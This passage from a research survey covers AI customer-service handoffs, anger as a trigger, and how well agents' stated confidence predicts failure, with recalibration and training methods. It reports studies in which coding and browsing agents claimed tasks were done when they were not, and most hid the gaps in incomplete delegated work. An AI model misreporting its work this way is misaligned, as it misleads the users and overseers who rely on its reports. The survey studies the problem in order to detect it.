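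Research on predicting IBM's escalations started from what experienced support staff look for. *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020) lists changes in a ticket's severity, the involvement of support analysts and the wait for a first response. In *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, Montgomery, Damian and Bulmer (2020) found that a model did better with features drawn from the analysts' knowledge than without them. A long wait may well make a customer angry, but a company can get the length of the wait from its records without guessing their mood.

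*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks in which language models played customers with 22 different emotions, from exasperation to excitement. When agents failed, it was usually because they misunderstood requests, took wrong actions or left out necessary ones. In every domain, less than 1.7% of the faults involved neglecting the customer's feelings. The benchmark also has an unemotional version of each task. Comparing the two versions could show whether anger makes failure more likely, but the main results cover only the emotional ones.

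Another simulation did find a link between mood and failure. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), simulated people tried to complete tasks with a product. When the share of negative thoughts rose by ten percentage points, they needed 1.5 more steps and their success rate was 9% lower. The analysis controlled for the task, so the link isn't just due to harder tasks being more annoying. Most likely, the simulated users grew frustrated because things were going wrong.

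Anger may also cause failures. According to *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), models apologized far more often to impatient users. Each simulated conversation was limited to 30 steps, so the apologies left fewer steps for the task, and they could make the user more impatient. An agent can therefore fail at a simple request because the customer is angry, even though mood and complexity are unrelated.

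### Predicting the moment to transfer

Researchers have also trained models to predict when a chat should go to a person. In *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), experts labelled every message in 7,500 chats from the Chinese shopping site Taobao as "normal" or "transferable". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and repeated messages could also count.

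The resulting network used an emotion score, the difficulty of the wording and a comparison with earlier messages. Liu and colleagues measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of messages needing a handoff that the network found with the share of its alarms that were right. F1 was 67 on chats about clothing and 69 on chats about makeup. Removing the emotion score lowered F1 by 1.1 points on the clothing chats and 3.6 on the makeup chats, while removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered it by 3.5 and 5.5.

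This is weak evidence for or against handing off angry customers. Negative emotion was part of the definition of a transferable message, so the emotion score would have helped the network identify those messages even if angry customers were no harder to serve. But the network could still detect anger from the words themselves after the score was removed.

The labels also don't account for the drawbacks of a handoff. More than 90% of the chats contained at least one transferable message, so a perfect predictor would send nearly every customer to a person. That may have been reasonable for the chatbots of 2020, but an agent that did the same would handle few chats without a human.

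A useful idea from this work is to give partial credit for a transfer at nearly the right moment. If the prediction is Δ messages away from the right one and T is the tolerance, the score in its simplest form is

score = exp(−Δ² ÷ 2T²)

With a tolerance of one, a transfer that comes one message early or late scores 0.61. An extra setting lets a company score early and late transfers differently. For example, a company that cares more about customers than about staff time can score the early transfer at 0.72 and the late one at 0.37.

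In a follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one network to predict both the transfer and the customer's final rating. They treated trouble late in the conversation as a worse sign for the rating than earlier trouble, since customers who are unhappy near the end tend to leave unhappy.

### The case for using anger

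People who recommend sentiment triggers can accept that angry customers often have simple problems. One reason they give is that anger may reveal an earlier mistake. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a customer complains because the chatbot has just given her a poor answer about shipping.

Some customers also need a person for reasons unrelated to how hard the task is. A man closing his late wife's account may need only one form, which an agent can fill in, but he may not want to deal with a machine that day. Cognizant makes a more commercial version of this argument about long-standing and valuable customers, saying that even if the bot can handle the request, "it shouldn't".

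Losing a customer is also a cost, and the seller can count it the same way as the cost of refusing a request for a human. The seller has to compare how often angry customers leave when they get a person and when they don't. Angry customers probably leave more often than calm ones whoever helps them, and a handoff wouldn't remove that part of the difference.

Cognizant gives no figures for any of this. It warns against fixed rules, such as transferring a customer after two negative comments, and recommends adjusting the threshold based on what happens after each handoff.

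### Anger and danger

The agent needs a different rule for a customer who mentions suicide, threatens someone or describes a medical emergency. "Please close my account, I won't need it after tonight" contains no insults or angry words, so its sentiment score might be close to neutral. "This delivery is killing me" could score as strongly negative even though nobody is in danger.

Missing the first message can do so much harm that a company should treat danger as a named topic in its written policy, with its own detector and its own handoff destination. The customer should go to someone trained to respond instead of the ordinary support queue, and the agent should give her emergency contacts without waiting for that person to become free.

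### Acknowledge, solve, transfer on request

If anger gets a customer to a human sooner than a polite request does, customers have a reason to act angry. Polite customers then wait longer, and anger becomes a less useful signal as more people learn to fake it. A company can avoid this by handing off at least as quickly when a customer simply asks for a human.

The exam guide's procedure for complaints is a middle course. For the smashed lamp, an agent following it might write: "I'm sorry it arrived broken. I can send a new one today, or connect you with a colleague if you prefer." This takes one message, and a customer who only wanted a lamp doesn't need a handoff.

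The guide is less clear about a customer who rejects the solution without asking for a person. In its example of a refrigerator that breaks after two days, the agent offers a warranty replacement and escalates if the customer "is not satisfied". In the example of the angry complaint about quality, the agent waits for the customer to ask for a person. Escalating without being asked is safer when the agent has nothing else to offer, because more sympathy won't change the offer.

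The acknowledgement should be short. Singh and colleagues found that empathetic replies were associated with more follow-up questions in every group of models they compared. Success was slightly higher with sad customers in some settings, but lower with most fearful ones. The agents may have shown more empathy in conversations that were already going badly, so this doesn't prove that empathy does harm. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure against transferring angry customers immediately.

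When a customer gets angry, the software can also have a second model check the agent's last answer against the policy, which costs only cents and is cheaper than a handoff. If the check finds that the agent invented a refund rule, the agent can correct the mistake or hand the case to a human. If the customer was only angry about the lamp she bought, the seller has spent almost nothing on the false alarm.

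## How well does an agent's stated confidence predict failure?

An agent can rate its confidence in every case, so a handoff trigger based on those ratings doesn't depend on a customer complaining. A company that checks answers only when customers get angry misses the wrong answers that customers believe.

### Ways to get an estimate

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence as a number in its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Each reply contained a short answer and a probability that it was right.

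A developer can also ask the model for its confidence in a separate prompt after it answers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The developer can instead ask before the agent starts work. A handoff at that point also saves the time and compute the attempt would have used.

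The third method uses a second copy of the model as a reviewer. For a refund, the copy would read the conversation, the policy and the proposed payment, then estimate the chance that the payment is correct.

An agent's stated confidence depends partly on how the question asking for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. Between 4% and 9% of the ratings crossed a cut-off of 0.8. A seller that rewords its prompt may therefore change which cases its employees receive, even though the agent works as before.

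Software can also estimate an agent's confidence without asking the model for it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each, and software can average these probabilities over an answer. The average mostly measures how predictable the text is, so an agent can assign a high probability to every token in a refund call and still refund the wrong order. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), token probabilities were the weakest predictor of an agent's success among the methods compared. Most providers of leading models also don't reveal these probabilities.

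Software can also run the same task several times and measure how often the results agree. This multiplies the cost and works poorly for agents that act in the real world, where each run could issue another refund. Several runs can also repeat the same mistake. In Meyer and colleagues' test, three extra attempts all repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

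### From questions to tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can often predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found less encouraging results. Meyer and colleagues summarize that line of work as showing that models are systematically overconfident, that the prompt has a large effect, and that no one way of asking for confidence works best in every setting.

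Both studies concerned answers to questions. An agent that repairs software has to find the fault, edit several files and avoid breaking anything else, so its confidence estimate has to cover the whole sequence of actions.

### One hundred coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. An attempt could take 15 minutes.

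A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. It then read the record of the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a variant of this review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving a number. The copy could read files but not run the tests.

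| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The ratings also ranked the attempts poorly. A developer can compensate for overconfidence by moving the trigger's cut-off, but that doesn't fix poor ranking. The next table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, with the 95% confidence intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

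| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.5. With 100 tasks per model and as few as 22 successes, the experiment is too small to distinguish a weak signal from none.

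Seeing the finished patch didn't seem to improve predictions. For all three models, estimates made before the work were better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

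Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its success rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, by 46 points against 38, so a rule of handing off any task on which confidence collapses would have tended to hand over the wrong tasks. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

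Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs made its ratings more realistic. One failed patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. Across all the tasks, the bug-finding prompt reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

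The bug hunt lowered GPT's ratings of good patches by 11 points and of bad patches by 12, so the ratings were no better at distinguishing the two. The other two models' ratings fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). That may be a real improvement, but these differences weren't significant either.

GPT's overconfidence was easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues used *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, and the ECE fell to 0.01. They don't say whether they fitted and tested the curve on separate tasks, so the true error may be larger. The curve keeps the ratings in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With such weak ranking, most of the corrected ratings would lie near GPT's average success rate of 35%, much like the earlier score A, which was perfectly calibrated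 but useless for choosing cases.

### What a cut-off of 0.7 would miss

Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the predictions on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher. A developer who handed off only tasks rated below 0.7 would have missed those cases.

The ordinary review after the work did worse than that average. The three models failed in 216 of their 300 attempts, and 72% of the ratings on failures were at least 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have let through about 156 bad patches. With the bug hunt, it would have let through about 97. A higher cut-off would catch more, but it would do little to separate Gemini's good patches from its bad ones, because most of Gemini's ratings after the work were close to 100% for both.

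Asking models from other companies might not help either. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models also weren't reliably stricter with each other's patches than with their own. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated Gemini's patches 23 points lower than its own, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

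A weak ranking can still save the seller money. The earlier trigger did so with an AUROC of about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT's ranking, with an AUROC of 0.58, could do the same if it is better than chance, but the interval extends down to 0.46.

These agents also failed so often that, at the seller's break-even rate of 10%, a person should review every patch. A confidence trigger is most useful for an agent that usually succeeds, and a benchmark this hard is a poor guide to how well the trigger would work for such an agent.

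### Asking the agent that does the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments that asked models about their own chances of success. In the first, before trying each of 1,140 short Python problems, the models had to predict whether they could solve it. The prompt warned that failing later would have very serious consequences. All of the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models did this better than the less capable ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

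The second experiment tested whether models become more realistic about their chances of success after failing. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for a mistake. Half the contracts were beyond its ability, and it saw the result of each one it accepted. By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average.

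Some models nevertheless became more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. For most models, the AUROC improved only slightly, so the extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts rather than choosing better ones. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so telling them to weigh costs and benefits more carefully would do little about the main problem, which was the estimates themselves.

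In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software tasks, and gave a new confidence estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved how well it ranked their attempts, but later it also rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models ranked their attempts significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

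Barkan and colleagues found that some models grew more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues mostly saw confidence fall. In one study the working agent judged itself, and in the other a separate copy read its record. The models and tasks also differed, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. A developer who wants to use changes in confidence as a trigger has to measure them in the system that will use the trigger.

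### Do newer models do better?

The newest models in these two studies date from late 2025, and later ones may behave differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had each agent rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also better at ranking their attempts by likelihood of success on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and booking changes. On GAIA, a set of general research and office tasks, this ranking had not improved, and some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

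The customer service result is the most relevant to the seller, but it comes from only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 others because an earlier review had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. The agents looked better calibrated without the flawed tasks, because an agent that is confident and right seems overconfident when the key is wrong. A seller that grades its agent against employees' decisions will have the same problem whenever the employees are mistaken.

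*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models weren't always better calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested the most recent models using yes-or-no claims instead of probabilities. Agents wrote programs to control a robot and then stated whether the task had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38, and in 11 of 41 when it ran in different software.

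A rule that hands off unless the agent claims success would have caught 17 of Astra's 20 failures and needlessly handed over one of its 55 successes. This is much better than anything Kaddour and colleagues found. But 20 failures is a small sample, and the robot's camera and sensors gave the agent evidence about the result that a reviewer reading a patch doesn't get.

An agent's claim that it has completed a task can be much less reliable when the evidence is misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 55% of the runs it declared complete. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order. Ordinary websites don't forge messages, so error rates there should be lower, but a faulty payment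 system could also show a refund agent a false success message.

### Where stated confidence works

On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, the confidence stated with each answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three more answers had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. The exact values are uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors, but ranking answers by stated confidence was clearly useful.

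*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports more uneven results for grading student work. Three small models had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.68. The weakest used only three different confidence values, so a developer has almost no choice of cut-off.

A web-search agent's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still be useful for triggering a handoff. In *BrowseConf* (2025), even the best model was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90–94%. But answers rated below 70% were almost never right, and those rated above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. Handing off everything rated below 70% would have produced almost no needless handoffs, but it would have missed the many failures with higher ratings.

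*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research tasks. The agents' final confidence rating separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. It ranked runs better than token probabilities did and, in most comparisons, better than agreement across eight runs of the same task.

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of outcome with the same four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

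| Benchmark | AUROC of the agent's own rating | AUROC of a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 0.85–0.94 | 0.87–0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.70–0.83 | 0.74–0.83 |
| AppWorld (errands across simulated apps) | 0.58–0.83 | 0.63–0.81 |

The second copy ranked attempts better in eight of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a small margin. The software results are much higher than those of Kaddour and colleagues, but the models differ, the tasks are older, and each model wrote its patch in a single call instead of working through many steps.

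Confidence ratings can be unreliable even when each one covers a single question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a teenager's writing. Five gave confidence ratings that were either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong, apparently because the models treated a writing style as a sign of age. For some of them, a rule that hands low-confidence answers to a human would have handed over the answers more likely to be correct.

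### Why a long task can be harder to judge

Small misjudgements add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes the task correctly about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is 13%. An agent that overrates itself by one point per step would therefore overrate the whole task by 24 points. (Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller.)

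A long task also has more requirements to overlook. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". It had used the wrong branch, so the work never reached the one the user's request concerned. Each step had succeeded, so the report sounded reasonable.

Agents may also have learned to present incomplete work as complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) looked at reviews that agents had partly delegated and left incomplete. Across six models, 83–100% of these reviews didn't disclose the gaps. This may be because training rewards work that looks complete without checking that it is.

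Task length can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' research tasks took 14 to 32 steps on average and the final confidence ratings still ranked them well by likelihood of success. At the end of a search, an agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question. It has less to check against in the AppWorld errands, where a failed attempt often shows no sign of error. For example, every app can return a success message even though a delivery is booked for the wrong day.

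Timing mattered more in the research tasks. Halfway through, no measure Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search and started another, so their confidence in the first did little to predict whether the final answer would be right. In one benchmark, 87% of runs included such a switch. At the end, confidence rose 15 points above its earlier average when the answer was right and fell 6 points below it when the answer was wrong.

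A research agent can estimate its confidence after it finishes, because a person can discard a bad answer before anyone uses it, but a refund agent has to give its estimate before it sends the money. The refund task is short, like a trivia question, but a mistake can be as hard to see as in AppWorld, because the payment system shows success whether or not the customer was owed anything. To find out which similarity matters, the seller can record the agent's ratings for a few hundred refunds and have employees check the outcomes. Those records could also help correct the ratings or train the agent to predict its own failures, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) attempts.

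## Can training or recalibration make confidence a usable trigger?

Once the seller has a few hundred refunds with both the agent's rating and an employee's verdict, it can use them to correct the agent's ratings, train the agent to give better ones, or train a separate model to predict failure from the log.

### Correcting the numbers

*Recalibration* replaces a stated probability with the success rate of past cases that had similar ratings. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues used on GPT's ratings, does this with a smooth curve. A common version uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

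log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

The developer chooses the a and b that best fit the labelled cases. Suppose 85% of the refunds rated 95% turn out right, and 70% of those rated 80%. The curve through these two points has a = 0.57 and b = 0.06, and it turns a rating of 99% into 94%. A refund now needs a rating of about 98% to meet the seller's 90% threshold, and any refund rated lower goes to an employee.

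As long as a is positive, the correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. If the agent rates a bad refund at 97% and a good one at 96%, the bad one will still look safer after the correction.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) show this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* using *temperature scaling*, a simpler correction with b fixed at zero. They applied it to an agent's token probabilities on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

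Temperature scaling keeps b at zero, so a rating of 50% always stays at 50%. This is a problem for an agent that usually fails but sounds sure. The agent seems to have got only about one question in ten right on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and its ECE there was still 0.436 after temperature scaling. Platt scaling avoids this problem because b can shift all the ratings down.

Using a separate calibration curve for each kind of case can improve the ranking, because it can change how cases of one kind rank against those of another. Suppose refunds rated 95% succeed 80% of the time and address changes rated 90% succeed 97% of the time. A single curve would always rank these refunds as safer than the address changes, but two curves would correct the order. Each curve needs its own labelled cases, though.

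### A reward for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Its stated confidence earns nothing, so a lucky guess pays as much as a well-founded answer. A developer can instead reward the confidence with

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

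p × [1 − (c − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. The model therefore earns the most by stating its true chance of success. If p is 70%, the model earns 0.79 on average by stating 70%, 0.75 by stating 50% and 0.70 by stating 100%.

A reward with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some rewards that seem just as sensible lack it. Suppose the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y. On a task with a 70% chance of success, stating 70% would earn 0.58 on average and stating 100% would earn 0.70, so the model would learn to state 100% whenever success was more likely than not.

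### Training on single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two rewards. Their model earned a point for a right answer and lost (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the confidence is accurate, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns zero even though its confidence is perfectly accurate. The model therefore does better with an answer that has even a 30% chance of being right.

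This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Under it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any bounded proper scoring rule, if the developer gives correctness enough weight.

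The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Trained on both rewards | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
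| Separate model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Unlike recalibration, the training improved the ranking of answers as well as the calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the ordinary model's probabilities for the words of its answer ranked the answers slightly better. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, though a developer could probably fix that with a recalibration curve. On mathematics problems, the separate model also ranked answers better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but running a second model adds to the cost.

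Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than training did. It lowered the ordinary model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on both rewards had an ECE of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

The trained confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar material, with an ECE of 0.21 across six other sets of questions. That is less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only on correctness, but an error of 21 points is far too large for a seller who needs to tell 85% from 95%.

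### Training on whole tasks

An agent has to judge the outcome of a task it hasn't finished. Ashutosh Hathidara, a researcher at the software company SAP, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole task would succeed. Hathidara scored each confidence rating against the eventual outcome, using the squared reward above.

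The agent worked in three simulated environments: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In the first experiment, it trained on about 1,000 recorded steps per environment. Hathidara also built a control that predicted success using only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output. The table gives AUROC values for predicting from a single step whether the task would succeed.

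| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step count and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence with the effect of step count and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training made a big difference, but in two of the three environments the simple control predicted success better than the trained confidence. The last row shows that the trained confidence also contained information the control lacked. The untrained agent's ratings contained almost no such information, with values between 0.479 and 0.534 after the same adjustment.

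Before training, the agent's average uncertainty about each next token (its *entropy*) also did well, with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. In ALFWorld, a developer could therefore have got a better ranking from the untrained model's token probabilities than from the trained model's confidence.

### Why a step counter does so well

Successful runs stop when the task is done, while failed runs often continue until they reach the step limit. Suppose ten runs succeed after eight steps each and ten others fail after 30. Every step after the eighth belongs to a failed run. A predictor that lowers its estimated chance of success with each step has an AUROC of 0.87 across all steps, although it uses no information about the tasks. Its AUROC over the first three steps is only 0.5, because it gives successful and failed runs the same estimates at each step.

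The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different confidence rewards and tested them on 128 new tasks. The control here used only the step count.

| Steps compared | Step count only | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.82–0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
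| First three steps | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First step only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |

Late in a task, a step limit works better as a trigger than the trained confidence and takes fewer resources. But by then the agent has spent the time, and a customer may have been waiting. Only the trained confidence helps early in a task. In a separate check with random variation switched off, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, so its first rating could not help predict which tasks it would fail.

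The trained agents' ratings were also much closer to the actual success rates. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant rating of 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero but been useless as a trigger. In the first three steps, where 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the ECE fell from 0.28 to between 0.05 and 0.13.

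### Which tasks, but not which attempts

A rating can be useful because it identifies hard tasks or because it detects that a particular attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara had the agent attempt each task several times and compared the ratings from successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve how well the ratings distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Over the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with differences within the margin of error.

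If a refund agent learned the same way, it might recognize at the start that orders paid for with two gift cards usually go wrong, and hand them to a human. But if it picked the wrong order in an otherwise routine refund, its confidence might not fall. TextWorld was a partial exception, because early ratings got better at separating attempts, but the AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51 after training.

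The improvement was also less useful for handing over whole tasks than one would expect from the AUROC. If a person had taken the half of the ALFWorld tasks with the lowest early ratings, the untrained agent would have succeeded on 36% of the rest and the trained agents on 35–36%. The untrained agent could already sort tasks this well after a few steps, so training mainly allowed the sorting to begin at the first step.

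Training raised the success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps from 49% to between 56% and 66%. At least 34% of these cases still failed, which is above the seller's break-even rate of 10%, so the seller would hand over even these. The method might help more with an agent that usually succeeds, but nobody has tested that. Each version had only one training run, and the live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks.

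### Scores from the whole record

A developer who can't retrain the agent can still train a small model on its records. The simplest approach combines the agent's confidence ratings from each step into one score. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last rating, the average and the lowest. If a refund agent is 95% sure of the customer, 60% sure of the order and 95% sure of the payment, the three scores are 95%, 83% and 60%. Using the lowest rating makes sense when a single mistake, such as refunding the wrong order, can ruin the task.

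*Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues' method, computes 48 measurements from the token probabilities of a run. They cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the run is. A logistic regression weights and adds these measurements to estimate the chance of success. Because the method combines many signals, it can change how cases rank by estimated chance of success, which a recalibration curve for a single rating can't do.

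Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the method on at most 500 labelled runs per benchmark. On GPQA, it had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the agent's stated confidence, and lowered the ECE from 0.45 to 0.10. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, even though the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03. The agent got so few answers right on that benchmark that a low estimate for every question was enough for good calibration. Neural networks that took the raw token probabilities as input did worse on SimpleQA, where 100 to 400 labelled runs were too few to train them reliably.

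Run length matters here too. When Zhang and colleagues combined seven benchmarks, five measurements of the run's length and structure alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48 measurements. Both values are probably too high. No single benchmark had an AUROC above 0.82, so part of the combined score must come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

These tests scored finished runs, but a refund agent needs the score before it sends the money. The seller could train the model on records cut off just before the payment call, then compute the score at that point in each new run. The seller would also need a language model whose provider reveals token probabilities.

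### Deciding at every step

An agent that estimates its chances throughout a task also has to decide when to act on the estimate. Shaikh treats this as an *optimal-stopping problem*, in which the agent can hand off now or pay for another step and learn more. If the only alternative to a handoff were to finish the task, the agent should hand off when its chance of success is below

q − handoff cost ÷ error cost + cost of the remaining steps ÷ error cost

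When employees are right 95% of the time, the first two terms give the seller's earlier threshold of 85%. If 20 steps remain at three cents each, the last term raises the threshold to 86%.

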